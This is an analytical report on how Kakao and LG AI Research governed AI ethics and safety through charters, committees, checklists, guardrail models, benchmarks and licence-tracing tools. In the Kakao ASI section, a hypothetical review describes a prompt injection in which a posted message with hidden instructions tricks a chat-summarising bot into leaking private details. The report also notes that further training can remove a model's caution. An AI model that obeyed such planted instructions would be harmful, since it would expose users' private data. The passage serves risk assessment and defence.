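# Kakao and LG AI Research: Self-Governance on AI Ethics and Safety, 2018 to 2025

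## Kakao, LG AI Research and Korea's AI rules

The South Korean organisations Kakao and LG AI Research wrote rules for their own artificial intelligence before the country had a general AI law. Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messenger, KakaoTalk, published an ethics charter for its algorithms in January 2018. LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of LG Group, the conglomerate best known abroad for televisions and home appliances, and it works under ethics principles that LG announced in August 2022. Self-governance here means the rules, reviews and reports that a company adopts without a legal duty to do so.

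South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of what Kakao and LG AI Research did on AI ethics and safety between 2018 and 2025 was therefore voluntary, though in 2025 they knew the law was coming.

### A messenger and a laboratory

KakaoTalk has close to 50 million users in a country of about 52 million people, according to 정's (2026) report from Kakao's technology conference, *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'*. Kakao has been adding AI features to the messenger. Kanana in KakaoTalk, which shares its name with Kakao's family of models, follows the context of a conversation and offers help before the user asks. Users can also open ChatGPT in KakaoTalk under a partnership with OpenAI. Kakao also plans a corporate split that would put KakaoTalk and the AI business in one company, Kakao AI, with a target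 of about 1 trillion won in yearly AI revenue by 2030, as 정 (2026) reported in *카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*.

Kakao's next product, Kanana Space, goes further into people's private affairs. It is a voice assistant that can go through a user's messages and report which ones need an answer. Kakao planned to test it with a limited group from December 2026. 정 (2026) reports in *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영* that Kakao expects users to approve important steps, such as sending a message or making a payment.

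Kakao also used to run Daum, one of Korea's two big portals, where software helped choose which news articles readers saw. From 2016 it kept an outside advisory committee on its media services. In April 2023 it rebuilt that committee as a nine-member News Transparency Committee and added two specialists in algorithms (Kakao, 2023). By June 2026 the AI startup Upstage had acquired AXZ, the portal's operator, according to *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push* (Lee, 2026), so Kakao no longer owns Daum, one of the services its first rules covered.

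LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020 to do AI research for the whole group, and its main users have been LG's own factories, laboratories and offices. In June 2024, for example, LG Display trained a system on some 300,000 internal documents so that staff could ask it about product quality and other production matters. In September 2026 the institute presented a set of "expert" models for manufacturing, science and finance. One of them, EXAONE Tabular, predicts future values from tables of raw numbers (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*).

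These systems descend from EXAONE, a line of models that began on 14 December 2021. The first version had about 300 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts during training. It handled both images and text, and LG's affiliates got access first, according to Jeong's *LG AI Research Institute Celebrates 1st Anniversary, Unveils 'ExaOne'*. EXAONE 2.0 followed in July 2023.

In August 2024, LG AI Research let outsiders download one of its models for the first time. It released a light version of EXAONE 3.0, with 7.8 billion parameters, for research use only. LG called the release "open source" in *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개* (2024). "Open-weight" is more exact, because people can download the trained parameters but the licence may restrict what they do with them. LG AI Research uses that term for EXAONE 3.0 in its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026).

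The pace then picked up. EXAONE 3.5 came in December 2024, the reasoning model EXAONE Deep in March 2025, and EXAONE 4.0, which combines ordinary answers with longer reasoning, in July 2025, again under a non-commercial licence. K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, followed in January 2026. The licence terms did not put people off. LG AI Research counted more than 500,000 downloads of the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 within two weeks, and 8.8 million for the whole series by December 2025. (Downloads are not users, since one automated system can fetch the same files many times.)

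LG AI Research released the first K-EXAONE under its own licence. It switched to Apache 2.0 for K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets businesses use a model commercially, modify it and pass it on. 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, pointed out that businesses no longer have to meet separate conditions from LG. The change is good for adoption, but LG also gave up one of the few ways a developer can control a model after other people have the files.

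The two organisations' risks differ mainly because Kakao operates its assistant as a service, while LG AI Research releases EXAONE's weights for others to run. Kakao can place a guardrail model, a separate model that flags harmful inputs or outputs, between its assistant and the user. If something goes wrong, it can change the filter or switch the feature off. LG AI Research cannot do this for copies of EXAONE on other people's computers, so it has to do its safety work before release, through training and red teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to make it respond harmfully). Even then, someone with the weights can remove some of the model's caution by training it further.

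Kakao's products can harm users much more directly than LG AI Research's. A bad answer from Kakao's assistant appears in someone's private chat, and an assistant that reads messages handles data that few people would knowingly give to a stranger. LG AI Research often reaches the public through another company, which spares it some of these risks but raises the question of whether the laboratory that trained the model or the firm that adapted it is responsible for a failure.

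The division has exceptions. LG AI Research also runs ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG employees. 권 and 서 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* that EXAONE 4.5, an image and text model from April 2026, is already used in a government safety-reporting service and in a drug-review system at the food and drug ministry.

### Where the voluntary rules came from

Kakao, a messenger company, published an ethics charter in January 2018, when almost nobody required or expected one. Concern about news was probably the reason. Koreans read much of their news through portals, and in October 2017 Naver, the larger rival of Kakao's portal Daum, apologised after one of its managers had moved football articles out of view at the request of the professional league. Kakao's charter, published about three months later, promised to keep anyone from tampering with its algorithms.

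The timing suggests a link between the Naver affair and Kakao's charter, but that link is an inference. In its 2023 announcement about the news committee, Kakao listed the charter and the release of its news placement history as responses to "social demands for algorithm transparency", without naming a particular dispute. It also dated these steps to "last year", which would be 2022, when Kakao extended the charter, rather than 2018, when it first wrote it. The other famous portal scandal of the period, over rigged comment rankings on Naver, became public only in the spring of 2018, too late to have prompted the charter.

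Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, is an even weaker candidate. The startup Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021 after it made hateful remarks about minorities and users objected to the use of private conversations in its training. People had uploaded those conversations from KakaoTalk to another Scatter Lab app, so the case involved Kakao's product but not its conduct. Kakao's charter was already three years old by then. LG's principles came nineteen months after the withdrawal, so Iruda could have influenced them, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did. LG AI Research cites the European Union's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act when explaining why it reviews its projects for ethical risks.

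In November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, published principles for AI services after consulting companies that included Kakao and LG Uplus, LG's telecoms business. Center for Research Ethics Information's *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황* reproduces these principles beside Kakao's charter, and both limit explanation where it would harm the company. The regulator wanted providers to give users understandable information about services that seriously affect them, so long as this did not harm the company's legitimate interests. Kakao had promised to explain its algorithms so long as this did not damage its competitiveness. A declaration by 72 member companies of the Korean AI association, also from 2019, contains a similar exception for trade secrets.

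A month after the regulator's principles, the government adopted a national AI strategy in which it promised ethics standards in line with those of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. The result was the National Guidelines for AI Ethics of December 2020. They rest on three principles: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Under these stand ten requirements:

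- protection of human rights
- protection of privacy
- respect for diversity
- prevention of harm
- public benefit
- solidarity
- data management
- accountability
- safety
- transparency

The guidelines are voluntary and apply to government bodies and users as well as developers.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is the international counterpart to the Korean guidelines. The member states agreed on four values and ten principles, including human oversight and fairness, and rejected the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also went further into practical policy than the Korean guidelines, asking governments to introduce ethical impact assessments for AI systems. LG AI Research later gave its own project reviews almost the same name.

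LG AI Research cites both documents and prepared its yearly report in accordance with them. This commits it to rather little, because neither document binds companies or sets a pass mark. A developer that follows both in good faith must still decide for itself how much testing is enough and which risks should stop a release. A company's own rules have substance only if they address those decisions.

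### National champions and an alliance

The state is now a partner of both organisations as well as their regulator. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition, which eliminates teams in stages, to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build applications. LG AI Research's entry is K-EXAONE. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that in August 2026 the ministry sent LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage through to the third stage and dropped the startup Motif Technologies, whose results on global benchmarks had been strong.

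Of the 100 points, 40 were for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for users. LG AI Research narrowly came first with both the experts, at 29.5 points against a four-team average of 28.75, and the general public, at 7.6 out of 10 against an average of 7.03. Safety counted for little in the published scheme. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) names safety and reliability among the seven subjects of a benchmark worth 15 points. If the seven had equal weight, those two together decided about four of the 100 points. SK Telecom won that benchmark, with 13.4 points against an average of 13.05.

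For this stage LG AI Research more than tripled the size of its model, to 750 billion parameters. Its co-head Woohyung Lim conceded that the improvement since the first stage might look gradual, but called it a necessary step towards competing with the world's largest models (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*). On 9 November 2026 the institute released K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version that developers can use for free through LG's servers. The institute aims to finish its third-stage model by January 2027 (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*). The ministry will pick the final two teams early that year (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

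A second government project, AI for All, is to give every Korean free access to AI services. On 19 August 2026 Kakao announced a consortium for it with 14 partners, four of them LG companies. LG Uplus tests the service at scale, LG Electronics connects household devices, and LG CNS, the group's IT services company, links public data and systems. LG AI Research supplies and improves K-EXAONE and also handles safety verification, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오, IT·의료·금융 등 14개사와 '모두의 AI' 사업 출사표*, so it has a role in checking the model it supplies.

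The project's rules partly explain the alliance. 서 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)* that at least half of the models in each service must be Korean ones that meet the foundation model project's criteria, at least 30 per cent must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 per cent may be foreign. Kakao therefore could not have entered with Kanana alone. In *카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스*, 정 (2026) reports that executives from Kakao and LG Uplus said Kakao plans to use two Kanana models and two EXAONE models, which people will reach through KakaoTalk or by telephone, and to apply its own guardrail model. Kakao wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027.

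Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that on 28 August the ministry chose the consortia of Kakao, SK Telecom and the telecoms company KT from six applicants and promised them 512 Nvidia B200 processors for the year. All three began closed tests on 16 October, with a public launch planned before the end of the year, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*.

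## Kakao's ethics charter and AI Safety Initiative

Kakao's Algorithm Ethics Charter of January 2018 consisted of five short promises. In the English wording of Kakao's *AI Ethics*, the company undertook to:

1. develop algorithms for the benefit and wellbeing of humanity, within the ethics of society
2. ensure that algorithms do not produce biased results
3. collect and manage training data in line with social norms
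4. keep anyone inside or outside the company from manipulating an algorithm
5. explain its algorithms so that users trust them more, "to the extent that it does not compromise corporate competitiveness"

Only the promise about manipulation is easy to check afterwards, because it concerns whether someone interfered with a ranking. The promise about bias needs a definition of bias, which Kakao did not supply. Software that ranks news or matches taxis to passengers treats people differently by design, so the definition would have to specify which differences count as bias.

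Some limit on explanation is sensible, because a spammer who knows exactly how a ranking works can game it. But Kakao wrote its exception to protect its own commercial position rather than to prevent abuse, and Kakao itself judges when the exception applies. It has sometimes explained contested software anyway. According to Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the group's second yearly report on technology ethics, the taxi-hailing affiliate Kakao Mobility put an account of its dispatch system on its website in 2022. In 2024, after repeated requests from taxi operators, it began to phase in a system that considers the driver with the shortest arrival time alongside the one its AI recommends. Ordinary users of Kakao's messenger lack the bargaining power that taxi operators have.

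### Revisions to the charter

Kakao added a clause on inclusion in August 2019, one on children and young people in July 2020 and one on privacy in May 2022. Its general reason was that the rules had to keep pace with changing technology. Under the inclusion clause, Kakao's technology and services should embrace society as a whole. Under the clause on children and young people, Kakao gives priority from the design stage onwards to keeping them away from unsuitable information and threats.

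A newly appointed committee of outside privacy advisers added the privacy clause to Kakao's charter as its first act, according to Lee in *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter*. Kakao also planned to introduce privacy impact assessments across its services.

In March 2023 Kakao replaced the charter with the Group AI Ethics Principles, which also apply to its affiliates. There were nine at first: social ethics, inclusion, human rights, non-discrimination, transparency, security and independence, privacy, user protection, and vigilance about unintended effects. Human rights, user protection and the admission that AI is imperfect and may have social effects its designers did not intend are more clearly new than the additions reported in the press. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report* (2023) lists these as ethical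 data collection, vigilance about bias and fuller explanation of algorithms, but the charter already had a promise on each. Kakao dropped the charter's separate promise about children, although the inclusion principle still mentions age.

The newer principles did not fully replace the charter. In 2024, Kakao Mobility and the IT affiliate DK Techin adopted both as their own rules, while Kakao Healthcare adopted the charter.

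The competitiveness limit remained after the change. Kakao now promises to tell users what the AI in a service is for, how the service uses it and what risks it carries, but only so far as this does not harm the company's competitiveness. In 2018 the limit applied to explanations of algorithms, but read literally, it now also applies to warnings about risk. The wording would allow Kakao to withhold a warning to protect its competitiveness, though it may never have done so.

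Kakao added the tenth principle, user agency, in October 2024 and presented it the following month at a United Nations forum on business and human rights in Geneva (Kakao, 2024). The principle commits Kakao to trying to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose autonomy or endanger their physical, mental or social safety. Kakao drafted it with the Korean Society of AI Ethics, explaining that flawed technology and over-reliance had together begun to threaten human lives. Of the ten principles, this one bears most directly on an assistant inside people's private chats. It also conflicts most with Kakao's business, because the company has targets for monthly users and wants people to return.

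### The committees and the checklist

In July 2022 Kakao set up a technology ethics committee, the Tech for Good Committee, to check whether the group's services followed its ethics rules, assess risks and make algorithms more transparent (Kakao, 2022). Most of its eight members were chief technology officers of affiliates, and all the members Kakao named worked for the group. The committee met eleven times in 2023. Kakao later described it as a consensus body in which affiliates exchanged views and agreed on a direction.

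Kakao wanted a firmer arrangement, so in April 2024 it reorganised the body as the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, a "control tower" that sets one policy for the whole group. The number of participating affiliates rose from eight to ten. Kakao appointed Lee Sang-ho of Kanana X, the unit in charge of its AI services, as chair. A chair from that unit can get a product changed quickly, but he also has a stake in its launch, which makes him a poor choice if the chair is meant to be independent.

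The subcommittee's main instrument is a checklist. Kakao first built a self-assessment tool of 63 questions, finished in November 2023, that linked each stage of development to the nine principles then in force. To make it usable across the group, it cut the list to seven items that it considered essential, including bias and transparency. The subcommittee agreed on the short version in June 2024 and introduced it that September. It covers four stages:

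- planning and design
- data collection and processing
- model development and implementation
- operation and monitoring

Before a launch, the affiliate's technology or AI leader fills in the checklist, its lawyers review it, and its chief executive signs it. The affiliate then sends it to the subcommittee, which keeps it on file. Affiliates must do the same for updates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* (2024).

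The signature is the best part of this procedure because it links a named executive to the decision. But the executive who signs also wants the product released, and Kakao describes no step at which the subcommittee can send a checklist back. Seven items are also very few for a checklist that covers everything from games to medical apps. Kakao concedes that completing it cannot guarantee that a service is free of risk.

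### How Kakao ASI works

Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) at its developer conference in October 2024. The initiative builds on the Group AI Ethics Principles, adding a risk management cycle and a three-level decision structure. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* reported that the cycle runs from design through testing and release to later updates, and covers harm from negligence and mistakes as well as from malice.

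The cycle consists of identifying risks, assessing them and responding to them. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* classifies risks caused by the AI as technical and those caused by people as ethical. Kakao says it separates them because each kind needs its own form of assessment, after which the company can set priorities.

The AI Safety team, founded in April 2024, runs the cycle and shares the results. It also draws on Kakao's legal, privacy, security, public affairs and PR staff. The ERM committee, which handles risk for the whole company and holds regular monthly meetings, reviews the results and decides which questions the executives need to consider. The executives give final approval for release. Like the subcommittee's chair, the AI Safety team belonged to Kanana X, so the ERM committee is the first independent body to review a product.

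Suppose a Kakao team wants a chatbot to summarise a group chat for a member who has been away, and asks AI Safety to review this hypothetical feature. The reviewers notice that the chatbot might attribute a remark to the wrong person, which is a technical risk. A member might also use it to collect everything a colleague has said about her health, which is an ethical risk. Someone could also post a message containing hidden instructions that trick the chatbot into revealing private details. This risk is both ethical and technical, because a person writes the malicious instructions and the model follows them.

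AI Safety then tests 500 summaries and finds ten that name the wrong speaker. In response, the product team links every line to the original message and blocks requests to profile a member. AI Safety finds two errors in a second test and sends this result to the ERM committee, and the executives approve the release. When the team later changes the model, the cycle starts again.

Two errors in 500 hardly matter if the friends are planning lunch, but they matter a good deal if the friends are settling who owes whom money. Kakao's public accounts of the initiative include no rule for deciding when such an error rate is acceptable. They contain no capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability (such as skill at writing malware) at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They also include no conditions for halting or withdrawing a release, and no results, such as how many products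 went through review and how many Kakao changed or rejected.

Kakao does not build the world's most capable models, so the missing thresholds matter less than the missing stopping conditions, which are useful for any service, however modest its model. KakaoBank, the group's online bank, has published at least part of such a rule. It grades each model as high, medium or low risk. Medium- and high-risk models must follow its compliance list, and high-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer.

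### Guardrail models and a Korean benchmark

In May 2025 Kakao released three guardrail models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Releases Free Models to Block Harmful Content in Generative AI*. Kanana Safeguard detects hate speech, harassment and sexual content in what users write and what the AI answers. Kanana Safeguard-Siren detects requests that could cause legal trouble, such as over personal data or intellectual property. Kanana Safeguard-Prompt detects attempts to attack the AI service itself. Kakao released all three under the Apache 2.0 licence.

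The models beat global competitors in Korean on the F1 score. This measure combines precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful messages that the filter catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A filter with a high F1 score on a test can still perform poorly in a messenger, where most messages are harmless. A hypothetical filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 0.9 on a test with equal numbers of each. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, about 92 per cent of the messages it flagged would be harmless. Kakao's filters may do much better than this, but a ranking by F1 does not show whether they do.

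Kakao tests its models with AssurAI, a Korean safety dataset. A consortium built it, although Kakao presented it as one of its own datasets at its 2026 developer conference, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*. According to *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), experts at the university KAIST designed the categories and wrote sample items, the data company Selectstar produced the rest through crowdsourcing, and specialists from the University of Seoul, Keimyung University and elsewhere looked for faults. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, also took part. Kakao's job was to try the dataset on commercial models and report back.

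AssurAI has 11,480 items, of which 9,560 are text and the rest are images, video and audio. They cover 35 risks, ranging from weapons and fraud to over-reliance on AI and loss of autonomy. The last two are the concerns behind Kakao's user agency principle. In the consortium's own text test, an AI judge scored four models from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). LG's EXAONE 3.5 averaged 3.90, Qwen 2.5 3.87, Mistral 3.79 and Llama 3.1 3.30. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, and the test did not include a Kakao model.

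In August 2026, Kakao supplied its own comparison, which tested two small Kanana-2 models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, on AssurAI's text items, again with an AI judge. *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다* (변, 2026) reported that both came first overall against models of similar size, including ones from Google and Alibaba. This is evidence about the models, and more than Kakao had offered for Kakao ASI, but Kakao chose the rivals and regrouped the 35 risks into five categories. A model that answers test questions safely can also still cause trouble inside a product that reads private messages.

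### What the yearly reports count

Kakao has published a technology ethics report every December since 2023. The first covers the committee's meetings, the new group principles and the self-assessment tool. In the second, Kakao counted 40 activities across the subcommittee and its affiliates. The total includes Kakao ASI and the guardrail work, but also an easy-to-read guide to KakaoTalk and a scheme for hailing taxis from convenience stores. These activities are worthwhile, but their number is weak evidence of whether Kakao's AI is safe.

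The 2024 report includes a more informative outcome figure. Kakao's Safebot automatically filters abusive comments, and between the second half of 2020 and 2023 the monthly number of news comments deleted after user reports fell by 94.7 per cent. The filter probably contributed to the drop, but fewer comments or fewer reports would also have lowered the number. The report has no comparable figure for the checklist, which is far more important to Kakao's self-governance.

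In its third report, Kakao returned to the protection of children and young people, a subject that had lost its own clause in 2023. It developed a youth protection checklist drawing on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a UNICEF impact assessment and the Korean regulator's standards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025). It also made a technology ethics training video for staff.

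### New rules for agents

Kakao designed its first rules for software that ranks content or answers questions. An AI agent also takes actions, such as making a booking, and each message it writes can look harmless even when the series of actions as a whole goes wrong. Kakao therefore presented version 2.0 of its AI Safety Initiative (ASI) on 13 October 2026. ASI 2.0 keeps the cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, but sorts them into 3 types, 5 dangers and 12 detailed risks, with a test scenario for each detailed risk.

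Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI Safety, said an agent needs a mechanism at each step to detect whether it has gone beyond what the user delegated to it. Kakao had not yet put such a mechanism in place but intended to do so as soon as possible. It had already built a platform for running safety tests, which replaced much of the manual work of collecting and scoring answers.

Kim also acknowledged in the presentation, 박 reported, that not every service can easily go through the full review. Kakao relies partly on guidance that teams receive in advance, including the seven-item checklist and guidelines on developing generative AI services. Some sorting is reasonable, since a company with many products can hardly send each small change to its executives. But Kakao has not published its rule for deciding what gets the full review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given KakaoTalk feature had one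 or only a checklist.

Kakao's new ethics standards group its values under the name SPIRIT: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. A second part, NORMA, is the system for putting them into practice. Both draw on the national AI ethics principles that the government adopted in August 2026, described by 정 (2026) in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*. For agents, Kakao distinguishes five areas of risk: who is in control, the agent's goals, its permissions, the resources it consults and its interactions. A new checklist covers the service's attributes, then its risks, then the controls, and ends with a verdict, according to 최 (2026) in *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게…카카오, 윤리 원칙 마련*. The first step could give Kakao a consistent way to decide which services need closer review.

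Kakao's ethics subcommittee, now under a new name and chair, has had a panel of seven external advisers since July 2026. These advisers helped draft the standards. A photograph of the drafting group shows Byeon Sun-yong, the ethics professor who had worked on the user agency clause, and Kim Myung-joo, head of the AI Safety Institute, with which Kakao has an agreement on joint testing.

On 13 October Kakao's Ha Jin-hwa said SPIRIT, NORMA and the checklist were in the final stage of internal and external review, as 박 (2026) reported in *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리*. Two days later Kakao announced it would apply the checklist before the end of the year, around the time Kanana Space was due to reach its first testers.

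## LG's ethics principles, project reviews and model tests

LG AI Research reviews its work project by project, and it publishes how many risks the reviews turn up and how many its teams deal with. Kakao has published no such figures for its checklist. The reviews rest on the LG AI Ethics Principles of August 2022, five values for everyone in LG Group who researches or uses AI. According to LG AI Research's *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research*, they commit LG's AI to:

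- humanity: benefit people and society, and do not violate human rights
- fairness: respect diversity, and avoid unfair discrimination based on individual characteristics
- safety: operate safely and robustly, and predict and respond to potential risks
- accountability: define who is responsible for what, and work as humans intended
- transparency: help customers understand how the AI works, and follow set standards for algorithms and data

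These principles are about as general as Kakao's promises, and LG added the reservation that they should not regulate "the autonomy of research". LG AI Research's current English version replaces "predicts" with "measures" in the clause on risks, which is more demanding because a measurement produces a number that someone else can check.

### Who applies the principles

LG AI Research first assigned AI ethics to a single task force, which trained staff and examined ethical problems in research. Now the AI Ethics Committee, made up of the institute's executives, makes the final decisions, and the AI Ethics Office runs project reviews and ethics training. In 2025 the institute added an AI Safety Task Force of ethics specialists, model researchers, guardrail developers and service planners, who work on the safety of EXAONE and the staff assistant ChatEXAONE.

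The task force is probably the most useful of these bodies because it brings together the people who find faults and the people who can retrain the model. But LG's own employees staff all of them, including the committee that makes the decisions.

Ethics officers from LG's main affiliates meet every quarter in the AI Ethics Working Group to compare cases and new regulations. The affiliates then run their own procedures. LG Uplus rates each AI service as high, medium or low risk, takes it through a 40-item checklist and red teaming, and can ask for changes before it approves a launch. (The LG Uplus ethics committee that is meant to take the final decisions was still only planned when LG AI Research published its account in February 2026.)

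### The AI Ethical Impact Assessment

LG AI Research piloted its reviews on selected projects in 2022 and 2023. Experts from several fields looked for ethical problems, ranked them by risk and difficulty, and checked at the end whether the team had dealt with them, according to LG AI Research's *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*. The institute publishes an Accountability Report each year on how it applies the principles. It released the first in January 2024 and stressed that no law required it to. The second came out around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.1] Inclusive AI*, and the third on 19 February 2026.

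In 2024 the institute extended the reviews to all its projects as the AI Ethical Impact Assessment. It has five stages:

1. A survey of the project's characteristics gives a first estimate of its risk.
2. The team identifies specific risks and describes them as concrete scenarios.
3. It works out measures against them.
4. It ranks the measures from P0 (highest priority) to P3 (optional) and gives each a person in charge and a deadline.
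5. When the project ends, LG AI Research checks each measure and records it as implemented or not implemented.

The 2024 assessments covered more than 70 projects and found 229 risks, according to LG AI Research's *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2] Responsible AI*. The 2025 assessments found 219 risks in about 60 projects, slightly more per project. Data problems made up 46 per cent of the risks in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025. The most common data problem in 2025, at 19 per cent of all risks, was training data that did not represent the situations a system would meet. Some researchers, apparently working on a tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries, responded by adding real users' questions and database layouts from more fields.

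The share of risks involving unclear responsibility for developing, running and maintaining a model rose from 8 to 14 per cent. LG AI Research attributes this to its growing number of outside partnerships, which is plausible because its models often reach the public through other companies.

Teams had implemented 82.19 per cent of the measures by the end of 2025, compared with 80.97 per cent the year before. LG AI Research publishes these rates as percentages, so the counts below are reconstructed as the whole numbers that match the published rates and shares and add up to 219.

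| Risk category, 2025 | Risks | Implemented | Left open | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 19 | 85.5% |
| System | 40 | 31 | 9 | 77.5% |
| Model | 28 | 23 | 5 | 82.14% |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Total | 219 | 180 | 39 | 82.19% |

In the data category, for example, 131 of 219 risks is 59.8 per cent, which LG AI Research rounds to 60, and 112 of 131 is 85.5 per cent. The total across all four categories is 180 of 219, or 82.19 per cent.

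For 2024, however, no whole number of the 229 risks matches LG AI Research's reported rate of 80.97 per cent. Dealing with 185 risks would give 80.79 per cent, and 186 would give 81.22. LG AI Research must have used some other total, perhaps because it counted measures rather than risks. The rise of 1.22 percentage points amounts to fewer than three items in 2025, which is too few to count as progress.

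A bigger problem is that the rate weights every item equally. The 39 open items might all be optional, or they might include the most urgent ones. LG AI Research could easily settle this by publishing the rate for P0 items separately, since it already assigns priorities in stage 4. It says the items remain open because projects were postponed or work was carried over into later phases or follow-up projects, and that it has linked the items to those projects. These are ordinary reasons for delay, but they do not help an outsider judge what harm the delay might cause.

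LG AI Research also does the checking itself. It checks whether a team carried out a measure, which is easier to establish than whether the measure worked. For example, teams agreed to hold regular progress meetings to address unclear responsibilities, but a team could hold every meeting and still not know who has to act when a model fails. The published results include no project that the assessment stopped or refused.

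Staff seem to notice the reviews. In the institute's own survey, they rated how well LG AI Research practises its principles at 4.2 in 2024, up from 3.8 in 2023, and rated the need for AI ethics at 4.6 in both years. One scientist who works on biology models said the assessment can seem burdensome to anyone who cares only about performance, but found it very meaningful. This comment is mild evidence in favour of the assessment, since a review that never got in anyone's way would probably find few problems.

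### Tracing training data with EXAONE Nexus

Copyright was among the main concerns in both years. It is hard to check by hand because a dataset's publisher may attach a permissive licence to material from older datasets with stricter terms. LG AI Research built an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, to trace datasets back to their sources and check the licences. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

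A user gives the agent a dataset's web address. The agent reads the page, looks for related papers and documents, and lists the datasets, AI models and software used to make the dataset. It repeats the search for each of these until it finds no earlier sources. This produces a tree of sources, and the deepest tree Kim and colleagues found had 16 levels.

The agent scores every item in the tree on legal criteria such as the right to modify the data and the presence of personal information. LG's framework has 18 criteria, of which the paper uses 14. Scores run from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). The overall score of a dataset *E* is

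*R*(*E*) = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × min *R*<sub>c</sub>(*d*)

where *w*<sub>c</sub> is the weight of criterion *c* and the minimum runs over every item *d* in the tree, including *E* itself. In other words, a dataset gets the worst score on each criterion that the agent finds anywhere in its ancestry. The score then puts it in one of seven classes, from A-1 (safest) to C-2.

UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for training chatbots, carries the permissive MIT licence and rates A-3 on its own. It drops to C-2 once the agent counts its sources, which include the web archive Common Crawl and text written by GPT-4. Providers of some AI models forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, and relabelling the data does not remove that condition.

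Kim and colleagues tested the agent on 216 datasets, drawn at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Five legal experts searched for each dataset's sources and licence terms and agreed on an answer key. Five professional lawyers, each handling a share of the datasets, competed against the agent. The score was the number of sources on both the competitor's list and the key, divided by the number of different sources across the two. If a dataset had four sources and a lawyer listed three of them and one wrong one, the score would be 3/5, or 60 per cent.

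The agent scored 81.04 per cent and the lawyers 64.19. The gap was smaller on finding licence terms, at 95.83 to 87.73. The agent took 53 seconds per dataset and the lawyers about 40 minutes. The agent cost $0.29 against $207 for the lawyers, although the $0.29 assumes that LG keeps a rented machine busy all month.

This is good evidence that the agent is better at a tedious search, but not that it is better at law. LG AI Research nevertheless presents the 17-point lead in its Accountability Report as "more precise risk detection". LG's lawyers still make the final judgement on each risk, so a review costs more than 29 cents.

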